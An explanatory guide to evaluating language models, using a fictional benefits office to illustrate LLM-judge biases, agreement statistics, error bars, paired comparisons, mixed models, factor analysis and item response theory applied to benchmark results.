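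Asking a judge the same question again does not reveal position bias. In tests by Norman and colleagues, Qwen 3 8B, a small model, gave almost identical verdicts each time but chose the answer in one of the two positions about 69% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed almost no position bias. The remedy is to run every comparison in both orders and count it as a tie if the judge's choice changes with the order. Grading one answer at a time avoids the problem.

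Answer length seems to affect judges' verdicts less than it once did. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between 21 judges' verdicts and the difference in length between two answers, though they used only one set of instructions. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested 15 judges and found that they penalised obvious padding, but some rewarded elaboration that looked like substance. The leading models were close to neutral. A simple correlation with length could miss this kind of bias, because the penalty for padding and the reward for apparent substance can offset each other.

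A judge's bias toward its own answers is harder to remove. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested twelve judges on criteria that a program could check, such as whether a reply contained no commas. Some judges were over 50% more likely to pass a failed criterion in their own answers than in answers from unrelated models. Most judges showed a significant bias on code, but only two did on following instructions. On HealthBench, a test of medical advice with more subjective criteria, the bias changed models' scores by up to 10 points. The reference there was a majority vote of five judges, because there were no human verdicts.

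Pombal and colleagues found that a vote among judges from different model families reduced the bias but did not remove it. NAAIMES also suggests using several judges or several rubrics and measuring how well they agree. At the very least, the benefits office should avoid a judge from the company that sells Model A or Model B.

The office also has to consider how well the judge handles different languages. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) cites earlier studies in which judges gave lower scores to text in languages with little training data. A low score for letters in a minority language could therefore reflect a weakness in the judge, the model or both.

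### Checking a judge against people

To check a judge against human grades, the office's staff randomly select 100 of A's answers and 100 of B's from the 500-question test, leaving out referrals. The judge then grades these answers, which caseworkers have already graded.

| | Judge: right | Judge: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers: right | 168 | 8 | 176 |
| Caseworkers: wrong | 10 | 14 | 24 |
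| Total | 178 | 22 | 200 |

The judge agrees with the caseworkers on 182 of the 200 answers, or 91%. That sounds impressive, but a judge that passed every answer would reach 88%, because most of the answers are right. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, then:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

The caseworkers pass 88% of the answers and the judge passes 89%. If their verdicts were unrelated, they would both pass 0.88 × 0.89 = 78.3% of answers and both fail 0.12 × 0.11 = 1.3%, so pₑ is 79.6%. Kappa is therefore (0.910 − 0.796) / (1 − 0.796), or about 0.56. Perfect agreement would give 1, and a judge that passed everything would get 0.

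The two kinds of error also need separate attention. The judge missed 10 of the 24 wrong answers, which is serious if its job is to stop bad letters. (With only 24 wrong answers, this rate is a rough estimate.) The results for each model are worse still:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right, according to caseworkers | 84 | 92 |
| Wrong answers that the judge passed | 8 | 2 |
| Right answers that the judge failed | 2 | 6 |
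| Right, according to the judge | 90 | 88 |

A judge can rank model A above model B even when B's answers are more often right. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows why this can happen even when the judge usually agrees with the true grades. A judge that agrees with them 91% of the time can still overstate or understate a model's score by up to 9 points. If it overstates one model's score and understates another's, it can reverse a true difference of nearly 18 points. An evaluator should therefore check the judge separately on each model.

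### How current judges perform

Checks of LLM judges published in 2026 had very different results, partly because the judges had different tasks. Judges did best on tasks with clear criteria. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), GPT-5.6-Sol sorted answers from four models into three grades. It agreed with human annotators on 90% to 93% of the answers, with a kappa between 0.82 and 0.88, and ranked the models in the same order as they did. It graded all four models slightly higher than the annotators did, with the largest difference, 2 percentage points, on its own answers.

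Norman and colleagues found that the same judge can do well on one test and only moderately on another. Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.88 on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, but 0.49 on MT-Bench, where the reference is human preference. Its raw agreement on MT-Bench was 85%, but that figure excludes items that people called a tie, so kappa's correction for chance does not explain the whole gap between the two MT-Bench figures. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 judges on MT-Bench and second from last on JudgeBench. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *JudgeBench*, had criticised earlier tests of judges for concentrating on human preferences. An office that needs correct deadlines should choose its judge by a test of correctness.

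Long documents are harder for model judges to grade. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, tested judges on outputs that averaged more than 9,000 tokens and found that the judges' reliability varied greatly between tasks. Giving DeepSeek-V4-Flash a reference answer raised its accuracy in deciding whether a long analysis reached the correct result from 60% to 89%. But when the same judge ranked the content of scientific surveys, adding a rubric lowered its accuracy from 78% to 61%, so an evaluator can't assume that a rubric helps without testing it.

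Several studies report that model judges agree with people more than people agree with each other. For Legal Research Bench, three attorneys and three candidate model judges graded the same 341 rubric items. Pairs of attorneys agreed 83.4% of the time, while each model agreed with the attorneys' majority verdict on 86.5% to 87.4% of items. However, a majority verdict is less noisy than one person's opinion, so the comparison favored the models.

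*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by comparing each human grader with the combined verdict of the others. On three sets of software tasks, such as rating summaries of code, the judges that earlier studies had rated best then fell below the human baseline. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 were not consistently better than those older judges. The tasks were subjective, and on one set people disagreed substantially about nearly half of the items. The study is therefore weak evidence about factual grading, but it gives good reason to distrust claims that a judge has outperformed humans.

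Drozdov and colleagues paid more attention to the type of error. They chose GPT-5.4 over Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, although the two agreed with the attorneys equally often. GPT-5.4 wrongly passed 5.6% of items and wrongly failed 7.0%, whereas Gemini wrongly passed 2.9% and wrongly failed 9.7%. The benchmark passes an answer only if it meets every criterion, so a judge that is too strict on single criteria can fail many good answers.

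### How many human grades a judge can save

An evaluator can keep a biased judge and correct its scores. In the office's sample, the judge's score for A is 6 points too high. If the judge later passes 89% of 5,000 new answers from A to similar questions, staff can subtract those 6 points and estimate that 83% are right. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. It removes the bias on average, but the 6-point correction is uncertain because it comes from only 100 human grades.

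Dorner and colleagues showed that a judge no better than the model it grades can at most halve the number of human grades needed. Let ρ be the correlation between the human grades and the judge's grades for one model. Even unlimited judge grades can reduce the number of human grades needed by a factor of at most 1/(1 − ρ²). They proved that ρ² cannot exceed 0.5 when the judge is no better than the model, which limits the factor to 2.

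The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- Every answer is either right or wrong, and the judge also gives a yes-or-no verdict.
- People grade a random sample of the answers.
- The estimate must be unbiased, meaning correct on average.
- The method uses only the grades and no other information about the questions.
- The judge agrees with the human grades at least half the time, but no more often than the model is right.

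Here, "no better than the model" refers to the last assumption. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right and the judge agrees with the human grades on 90. Even if the judge catches all 10 of the model's errors, it must also have marked 10 right answers wrong. Half of its "wrong" verdicts are then false alarms, so they are a poor guide to how many errors the model made. Combined with this judge's verdicts, 100 human grades would be at most as informative as 180 human grades alone.

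The office's judge saves less than that. It agrees with caseworkers on 92% of B's answers, and B is right 92% of the time, so the theorem applies. For A, the judge's agreement (90%) is higher than the model's score (84%), so the limit of 2 does not apply. But given the correlations in the sample, adding the judge makes 100 human grades worth at most about 150 for either model. Dorner and colleagues found similarly small gains on real benchmarks. The factor exceeded 2 only when strong judges graded much weaker models and in one test where judges could express uncertainty.

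The limit matters less when grading is much easier than answering. A judge given the correct deadline only has to compare two dates, so it may make far fewer mistakes than the model that had to work out the deadline. If it makes a quarter as many, the limit rises from 2 to 8. Evaluators can also gain a little by sampling easy and hard questions separately. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead builds the judge's rates of correct and false passes into the estimate.

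### Graders for the benefits office

The office keeps caseworkers as the graders for correctness, because its judge would have ranked the wrong model first. Staff read the ten wrong answers that the judge passed and find that most are well-written letters with a deadline that is wrong by a few days. They replace the single question "Is this letter correct?" with separate criteria for eligibility, amount and date, and give the judge the reference answer for each. They then have to validate the judge again on answers they did not use to rewrite the rubric.

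A program can count referrals, since both models use a standard sentence to refer a citizen to a caseworker. It can also search replies for the invented names and addresses from the data protection test, though people still need to look for disclosures that are worded differently. Bilingual caseworkers grade the letters written in minority languages.

The consistency test is the best use for an LLM judge because it produces far more letters than caseworkers could read. The judge has to decide whether two letters give the same advice, which is easier than deciding whether the advice is right. Because these are different tasks, staff need a new sample of human grades for the consistency test.

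## Sample size, error bars and what a difference means

Model A answered 80% of the benefits office's 500 questions correctly, and Model B answered 78%. If staff had picked 500 other questions, or run the same ones again the next day, both figures would probably have been slightly different. Before concluding that A is more accurate, an evaluator has to estimate how much the figures could vary by chance. Only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

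### Four sources of uncertainty

The choice of items matters because some questions are harder than others, and any test contains only a sample of them.

Models also answer the same question differently from one run to the next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran 12 agent set-ups ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Each set-up's best and worst runs differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature (which controls how random a model's choice of words is) to zero did not remove the variation, partly because the computers running the models do not repeat their arithmetic exactly. In one example at temperature zero, two runs were identical for 93 tokens. One then continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check", and only the second fixed the bug.

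Scores also vary with the wording of the prompt. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that accuracy on the multiple-choice exam MMLU varied only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, which changed the format of the answers, and many replies broke off too early to score.

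The last source of variance is the grader. Messing had three LLM judges assess 141 replies from the AILuminate safety benchmark. Differences between the judges, including their disagreements over particular replies and their reactions to different prompts, accounted for 73% of the variance in the overall result.

Adding items does not remove uncertainty about the prompt or the judge. When Messing used one judge and one prompt on data from Chatbot Arena, the 95% intervals with 2,000 comparisons contained the average result across all judges and prompts only 78% of the time, because more data had narrowed the interval around one judge's scores. Close agreement with people is not a full safeguard either. In the simulations in Arawjo's *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), the risk of a false finding was highest when several common measures of agreement on 1-to-5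 ratings were between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers usually call "almost perfect". Arawjo recommends always correcting judge scores with prediction-powered inference.

### The standard error of an accuracy

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, adapted standard formulas from other sciences to language models. Miller treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger set of possible questions. The standard error is the typical distance between the measured accuracy and the accuracy on that larger set. For n unrelated questions with right-or-wrong scores and a measured accuracy of p:

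SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For Model A, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or 1.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so A's accuracy is 80% ± 3.5 points. Halving the interval takes four times as many questions. The formula accounts for variation from the choice of questions and between runs, because both affect the scores it uses, but it doesn't account for variation from the prompt or the grader.

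The formula also works badly on small samples. Suppose the office has only 40 letters in one minority language, and A answers all 40 correctly. The formula gives 100% ± 0, as if there were no uncertainty. For a single accuracy measured on fewer than 100 items, Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval, which here runs from 91% to 100%. Arawjo advises against bootstrapping (repeatedly resampling the results) on samples this small because it usually gives intervals that are too narrow.

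Questions often come in related groups, such as several questions about one passage of text. A model that misunderstands the passage may get them all wrong, so ten such questions contain less information than ten unrelated ones. Miller corrects for this by adding a term for the pairs of questions within each group:

SE (clustered) = √(SE² + (1/n²) × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄))

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores on two different questions from the same group, s̄ is the average score, and the sum covers all such pairs, counting each pair in both orders. The extra terms roughly cancel if scores within groups are unrelated, but they increase the standard error if answers in the same group tend to be right or wrong together. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the correction tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which has 250 maths problems, each in ten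 languages, the standard error nearly doubled.

The office would face the same problem if its 500 questions came from 125 letters with four questions each. If scores on the same letter had a correlation of 0.3, the interval for A would widen from ± 3.5 points to ± 4.8. Translating 100 questions into five languages would not give the office 500 independent questions either.

### Comparing two models on the same questions

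A common way to compare two accuracies is to combine their standard errors as √(SE_A² + SE_B²), which gives 2.6 points for A and B. This formula assumes that the models' scores are unrelated, but both models answered the same questions, and many were easy for both. Staff can account for this by comparing the results question by question.

| | B right | B not right |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 360 | 40 |
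| A not right | 30 | 70 |

The 430 questions on which the models had the same result say nothing about which is more accurate. The gap comes entirely from the other 70. If a is the share of questions that only A got right and b is the share that only B got right, the paired standard error is:

SE (paired) = √((a + b − (a − b)²) / n)

With a = 0.08 and b = 0.06, the standard error is 1.7 points, so the 2-point gap has a 95% interval from about −1.3 to +5.3. Because the interval includes zero, the office has not established that A is more accurate, but A could still be 5 points better, so it has not established that the models are equally accurate either. Another reason for caution is that A's whole lead comes from the first 200 questions. On the 300 that staff added later, each model got 230 right.

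Readers of a leaderboard rarely have question-level results, but they can still roughly check a difference between two models by using the ordinary standard error of one model's accuracy. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models and found that the paired standard error of a difference is usually close to that ordinary standard error. The two are also close for the office, at 1.7 and 1.8 points. Wang's data covered only tests with right or wrong answers.

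Each additional comparison between models is another chance of a false finding. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models. Testing all six pairs at the usual 5% level produced at least one false difference in 19% of the simulations. Dividing the 5% by the number of comparisons (the Bonferroni correction) reduced this to 4%. On real results from six small models, 5 of the 15 pairs differed significantly before the correction and 3 after it.

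### How many questions would settle the gap

An evaluator can work out in advance how many questions a comparison needs. The answer depends on the smallest gap worth detecting, δ, and on how often the test should detect a gap of that size, which is its power. For a 5% risk of a false finding and 80% power, Miller's formula becomes:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ²

V, the variance of the question-by-question difference between the models, is 0.14 for the office. Detecting a true gap of 2 points would take about 2,740 questions, so staff would have to write about 2,240 more reference answers. Ignoring the pairing would raise the number of questions needed to about 6,500.

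If the measured gap stayed at exactly 2 points, about 1,340 questions would be enough for the interval to exclude zero. But the measured gap varies by chance, so with 1,340 questions a true gap of 2 points would have only an even chance of reaching significance. The office would need more questions to detect it reliably. With its current 500, it can expect to detect gaps of about 4.7 points or more.

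The office may not need to settle this gap, because accuracy is not the metric it chose. Under the caseworkers' penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, B leads 57 to 35 in points per 100 questions. For scores other than 0 and 1, the standard error is the standard deviation of the scores divided by the square root of n. Even without pairing, the 22-point lead has a standard error of 7.9 and an interval from about 7 to 37, and pairing would narrow it. The 500 questions are therefore enough to show that B does better under this penalty, although they are too few to show which model is right more often.

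### Accuracy on the benchmark and beyond it

Whether these intervals are right depends on what the accuracy is supposed to describe. In NIST AI 800-3, published in February 2026, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, distinguish two meanings:

- Benchmark accuracy is performance on the questions in the test and no others.
- Generalized accuracy is performance on all the questions that could have been in the test, because they are similar to those that are.

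The choice of items adds no uncertainty to benchmark accuracy, so only the variation between runs remains. If that variation accounted for half the variance in A's scores, A's interval would shrink from ± 3.5 points to ± 2.5. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The office needs generalized accuracy because it will receive new letters with questions beyond the 500 in the benchmark.

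Some published error bars support conclusions only about the tasks tested. The leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of agents on 89 computer tasks, bases its intervals on repeated runs of the same tasks. The intervals don't overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing also accounted for the choice of tasks and agent software, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point improvement on SWE-bench Verified typically takes nine runs of each agent, but this would establish an improvement only on the benchmark's 500 tasks, not necessarily on other software problems.

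### A mixed model, term by term

Keller and colleagues estimate generalized accuracy with a generalized linear mixed model (GLMM), which analyses all the models, questions and runs together. A basic GLMM for right-or-wrong answers, which may differ in detail from theirs, is:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = μ + αₘ + u_g + δᵢ

- p is the probability that model m answers question i correctly on any one run.
- ln(p / (1 − p)), the logit, converts this probability to a scale without limits, so that adding terms can never produce a probability below 0% or above 100%. A probability of 50% becomes 0, and 80% becomes 1.39.
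- μ is the overall average.
- αₘ is how far model m is above or below that average. It is a fixed effect, meaning that the analysis estimates a separate value for each model, because the evaluator cares about these particular models.
- u_g is how easy question i's group is, for example its topic or the letter it came from.
- δᵢ is how easy the question is compared with others in its group. Like u_g, it is a random effect: the analysis assumes that the values come from a bell curve centred on zero and estimates the width of the curve.

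Suppose A has an 80% chance of answering an average question correctly, so μ + αₘ is 1.39. A harder question with δᵢ = −1 lowers the sum μ + αₘ + δᵢ to 0.39 and the chance to 60%. An easier one with δᵢ = +1 raises the chance to 92%. A's generalized accuracy is the average chance over the whole bell curve of δᵢ. If the curve's standard deviation is 1 and there are no group differences, this average is about 76%. It is below 80% because hard questions lower A's chance more than easy ones raise it.

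Evaluators can add or remove terms. Długosz and colleagues needed only one random effect, for the template behind each problem, when they re-tested models on altered GSM8K problems. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) adds a term for each combination of model and language, because a model may do unusually well or badly in one language. These statistical models are closely related to item response theory because they estimate ability and difficulty together.

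### The test on 22 models

Keller and colleagues tried the method on simulated data and on 22 leading models' results from three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (exam questions in many languages). In the GPQA-Diamond results that NIST's *New Report* summarises, all the methods gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy, but a simple average with the ordinary standard error gave the widest intervals, averaging over repeated runs gave narrower ones, and the GLMM gave the narrowest.

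The GLMM also showed where the variation came from. A group of models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks. On the first, which asks about small tables of data, the models were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than on others. On the second, which asks whether an argument is logically valid, they were less consistent on each question, but their performance varied less between questions. An evaluator would therefore gain more from extra questions on the first task and more from repeated runs on the second. On GPQA-Diamond, the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models.

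### Assumptions, and when simpler methods suffice

The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions. The basic model assumes that question difficulties follow a bell curve, that questions are unrelated after accounting for their groups, and that a hard question lowers every model's logit by the same amount. If a question is easy for one model but hard for the others, the last assumption fails unless the evaluator adds a term for it. NIST points out that evaluators can check some of the assumptions against the data, and its finding of greater precision applies to well-specified models. No analysis can correct for questions that do not represent the wider set. If the office took its letters only from people who write fluently, a GLMM would give a precise estimate that applied only to those people.

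Leaving a term out of a mixed model can lose most of the benefit of pairing. Mandujano Reyes analysed 1,497 shared questions with a linear mixed model (similar to a GLMM but without the logit). The first version had a term for each subject but none for each question, and the standard error of a difference between two models was 1.57 points, about the same as without pairing. Adding a term for each question reduced it to 1.30, still slightly above the 1.28 from the ordinary paired formula.

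The paired formula is enough for comparing two models with one run each on several hundred shared questions, with the correction for groups if the questions are related. With fewer than 100 questions, Arawjo recommends the Bonett–Price interval, a version of the paired interval adjusted for small samples. A GLMM is worth the effort when the evaluator has many models, repeated runs or groups of very different sizes, or wants to know which questions are hard. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes UK AISI's version, which is also meant for expensive agent tests with fewer than 20 results per evaluation. This version uses results from related tasks to make each task's estimate more stable, but users have to state their prior assumptions and check that the calculation has worked.

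### More items or more repeats

Suppose an evaluator can afford a fixed number of replies. With n questions and K runs of each, the variance of the average score is:

(V_items + V_runs / K) / n

V_items is the variance between questions, and V_runs is the variance between runs of the same question. Doubling the number of questions, n, halves what both contribute to the variance of the mean score, while doubling the number of runs per question, K, halves only the contribution from V_runs. If a new question takes no more resources than another run of an old one, the best choice is to run as many questions as possible once each.

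Repeating runs on the same questions becomes worthwhile when new questions are expensive or have run out. If preparing a question costs as much as c runs, the best number of runs per question is about √(c × V_runs / V_items). In Miller's example, where question difficulties are evenly spread, two runs per question cut the variance by a third compared with one run, four cut it by half, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds.

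Studies disagree about whether the choice of questions or variation between runs adds more error, mainly because they measure different things. In Messing's analysis of average scores on MMLU, differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance. Running each question three times led to 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as a plan that added questions first and then prompt wordings. Wang studied differences between pairs of models and found that variation between runs was usually the larger source. On MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, its standard error was about twice that of the choice of questions. Pairing explains most of the contrast. A hard question lowers both models' scores, so its effect largely cancels out of the difference, but random variation in their replies does not. The result also depends on temperature. On a coding test, variation between runs was the larger source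 at 0.8 but the smaller one at 0.2.

The office can find how much of its variance comes from questions and how much from runs by running 50 of its questions several times on both models. Suppose that three-quarters of the variance in the difference between A and B comes from variation between runs, and that writing a reference answer takes as long as grading five runs. The formula then gives about four runs per question. With four runs, the office would need about 1,200 questions to detect a 2-point gap, instead of 2,740 with one run each, and would use about a third less staff time. If it kept only the existing 500 questions, it could not reliably detect gaps smaller than 2.3 points, however many times it ran them.

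When an LLM does the grading, it may be better to pay for more judges. On AILuminate, Messing projected that using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Going up to five prompts and running everything eight times would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

Because B's lead under the office's own metric is already clear, staff decide not to write 700 more questions to measure the gap in accuracy more precisely. They use the time to work on letters in minority languages, where 40 letters are too few to distinguish a model that is always right from one that is wrong one time in twelve.

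## Testing whether the dimensions are separate

The benefits office treats correctness and abstention as two dimensions because caseworkers care about them for different reasons, but models that score well on one may also tend to score well on the other. If two tests rank every model in the same order, running both does not help an evaluator pick the best one. The tests may still measure different abilities that happen to be correlated in the models tested. Children's shoe sizes and reading scores, for example, both rise with age, but shoe size does not measure reading. Even with identical rankings, the best model may be good enough on one test and not on the other.

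### Reading a table of correlations

The office cannot tell whether correctness and abstention are separate dimensions from Models A and B alone, because any two tests that give two models different scores correlate perfectly, positively or negatively. Suppose several benefits agencies pool their results for 40 models on four tests. Two tests measure correctness, using past letters and questions from advice groups. The other two measure abstention, using questions the guidance cannot settle and letters that omit a fact the answer depends on.

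| | Past letters | Advice groups | Unsettled rules | Missing facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past letters (correctness) | 1 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Advice groups (correctness) | 0.85 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Unsettled rules (abstention) | 0.30 | 0.35 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Missing facts (abstention) | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 1 |

The correctness tests correlate strongly with each other (0.85), as do the abstention tests (0.70), which is convergent evidence. The discriminant evidence is the much lower correlations between correctness tests and abstention tests, at 0.20 to 0.35. If those correlations were also around 0.8, the agencies would have no statistical grounds for reporting abstention separately.

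Chance errors in two tests lower the correlation between them, so a correlation below 1 does not prove that the tests measure different things. If both tests have a reliability of 0.8, their scores would correlate at only about 0.8 even if they measured the same ability.

Real benchmarks separate much less clearly than those in this invented table. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* sorts benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, and reports a median rank correlation of 0.79 within categories and 0.68 across them. Part of this agreement comes from the choice of models. METR's time horizons, for example, cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any benchmark would rank those two the same way. Correlations among models of similar age are therefore more useful to a buyer choosing between current models, although they are rougher estimates because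 they are based on fewer models.

### Factor analysis

With dozens of tests, nobody can judge the pattern by eye. Factor analysis looks for a small number of unobserved abilities, or factors, that would explain the correlations. Its basic equation is:

x = Lf + e

Here x is a model's scores on the tests, f is its factors, and e is the part of each score that the factors do not explain. L contains the loadings, the weights that connect each test to each factor.

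If a single factor explained the agencies' table, the correlation between any two tests would equal the product of their loadings. The correctness tests would need loadings of about 0.92 to correlate with each other at 0.85, and the abstention tests would need loadings of about 0.84. Correctness and abstention would then correlate at 0.92 × 0.84, or 0.77. The actual correlations are 0.35 or less, so one factor is not enough.

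Researchers often decide how many factors to keep by comparing the data with random tables of the same size and keeping only factors larger than chance would produce. Two other choices are less objective. Different sets of factors can reproduce the same correlations equally well, so the analyst needs a rule for choosing between them. The analyst also names the factors, usually after the tests with the highest loadings, but a convincing name isn't evidence that the construct exists.

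### Item response theory

Factor analysis of benchmark scores cannot show whether the questions inside a benchmark belong together. Item response theory works with the individual questions. It estimates how hard each one is, as NIST's mixed model does, and usually also how well it separates strong models from weak ones. In the common two-parameter version, the probability that a model answers a question correctly is:

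P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

- θ (theta) is the model's ability. By convention the average is about 0 and the standard deviation about 1.
- b is the question's difficulty, which is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of answering correctly.
- a is the question's discrimination, or how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes b.

Nobody has to supply these values. A program estimates them all together from a table of which models got which questions right. The effect of discrimination is easiest to see with a question of average difficulty (b = 0):

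| Discrimination | Weaker model (θ = −1) | Stronger model (θ = 1) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.2 | 45% | 55% | 10 points |
| a = 1 | 27% | 73% | 46 points |
| a = 2 | 12% | 88% | 76 points |

A question with a = 0.2 does little to distinguish stronger models from weaker ones. If a is negative, stronger models do worse, which often means that the answer key is wrong. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) applies the theory to 114 models and 20,986 questions to find such errors. Evaluators can also shorten a test by choosing questions whose difficulty is close to a model's estimated ability. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) reports higher validity and less variance on MMLU with a fiftieth of the questions.

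The estimates can be fragile because a typical data set has thousands of questions but only about a hundred models. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, split their models into two halves and picked the 25 HarmBench questions that discriminated best in one half. Those questions kept only 38% of their estimated discrimination in the other half. Adding priors that discourage extreme values raised this to 76%.

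A question may also depend on more than one ability. With two, the formula becomes:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d)))

The question now has a separate discrimination for each ability, and d sets its overall difficulty. Suppose a question from a test of social bias has a₁ = 0.4 for avoiding stereotypes, a₂ = 1.6 for reasoning, and d = 0. A model that is weak at avoiding stereotypes (−1) but strong at reasoning (+1) has a 77% chance of getting it right, while a model with the opposite profile has a 23% chance. The question would mostly measure reasoning, even though it comes from a test of social bias.

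### Model size and the structured capabilities model

The largest studies use the Open LLM Leaderboard, where Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, published results for thousands of freely available models until March 2025. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) analysed the scores of 4,395 of these models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, such as spotting sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled objects. In an ordinary factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the tasks' shared variance. Models with more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) tended to score higher on this factor, and Kearns suspected that it was largely a stand-in for size.

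The structured capabilities model that Kearns proposed instead makes two changes. It puts accuracy on a logit scale, after allowing for lucky guesses, and it lets size influence each ability:

ability = w × log(number of parameters) + remainder

transformed score = loadings × abilities + error

With both changes, three factors replaced the dominant one, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. One was strongest on simple counting and parsing, another on sarcasm and common-sense judgements, and the smallest on tasks that require tracking many steps. Kearns concludes that including size showed that the general factor was illusory.

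The results do not support that conclusion. Kearns also fitted a version with the logit scale but without size, and its three main factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%. The change of scale therefore broke up the dominant factor, with almost no contribution from size. Including size did improve the results on two standard measures that balance fit against complexity.

The new model's advantage in prediction is also uncertain. Kearns left out each task in turn and predicted its highest scores using abilities estimated from the other 18. The average squared error was 1.156, compared with 1.473 for an existing method. This difference was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from a single task. All 19 tasks were multiple choice and none tested safety.

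In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared six possible structures for all six benchmarks on the same leaderboard. They preferred one with a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. In item response theory, this means each question has one discrimination parameter for general ability and another for its benchmark's factor. The general factor rose strongly and consistently with model size, but the instruction-following factor did not and depended mainly on how developers had trained the model after pretraining.

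The choice of structure matters most at the top of the ranking. When Hardy and colleagues ranked models on the general factor alone, only one model from the leaderboard's top 1% stayed in the top 1%, although about 90% stayed in the top tenth. When they assigned questions to benchmarks at random, some of the more flexible structures still fitted well. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that a benchmark's label describes what its questions have in common.

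### Looking inside benchmarks

*BenchMIRT*, released in September 2026 by the nonprofit research institute Ai2, applies a version of item response theory that allows for several abilities to the results of 100 models on more than 34,000 questions. The questions come from six benchmarks of general reasoning and ten of safety. The method was not given these categories, but it found two main dimensions that matched them each time the researchers ran the analysis.

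Most benchmarks lined up with the expected dimension, but some did not:

- BBQ, the test of social bias, followed reasoning much more closely than safety. Desai and colleagues had found a similar pattern using whole benchmark scores.
- On WMDP, which tests dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, better reasoning went with lower scores. The scoring rewards a model for not providing the knowledge, so a model can do well by being ignorant.
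- WildJailbreak mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that a model should answer. The harmful requests followed safety, while the harmless ones followed reasoning more closely.
- HarmBench's questions about crimes such as phishing followed safety, but its requests for copyrighted text, such as song lyrics, did so much less.

Ai2 points out that this does not make the benchmarks faulty. A bias test has to use questions that someone can reason about. When a benchmark mixes different kinds of questions, as WildJailbreak and HarmBench do, evaluators can report results for each kind separately without writing new questions.

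### One large factor and a small one

The Open LLM Leaderboard covered only models that anyone can download, so developers' most capable models are mostly missing from it. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* includes them. It uses principal component analysis, which finds weighted sums of benchmark scores that capture as much of the variance as possible. Unlike factor analysis, this method has no separate error term for each benchmark.

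The first component captured about half the variance and gave every benchmark a positive weight. Models that were good at graduate-level science, for example, also tended to be good at programming. The second component was only just larger than random data would produce. It gave positive weights to tests of computer use and office work, and negative weights to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, hence the name "Claudiness".

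This analysis used benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight scores. It estimated the missing scores from similar cases, which may make the benchmarks look more alike than they are. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rankings do not apply to current versions of Claude or GPT.

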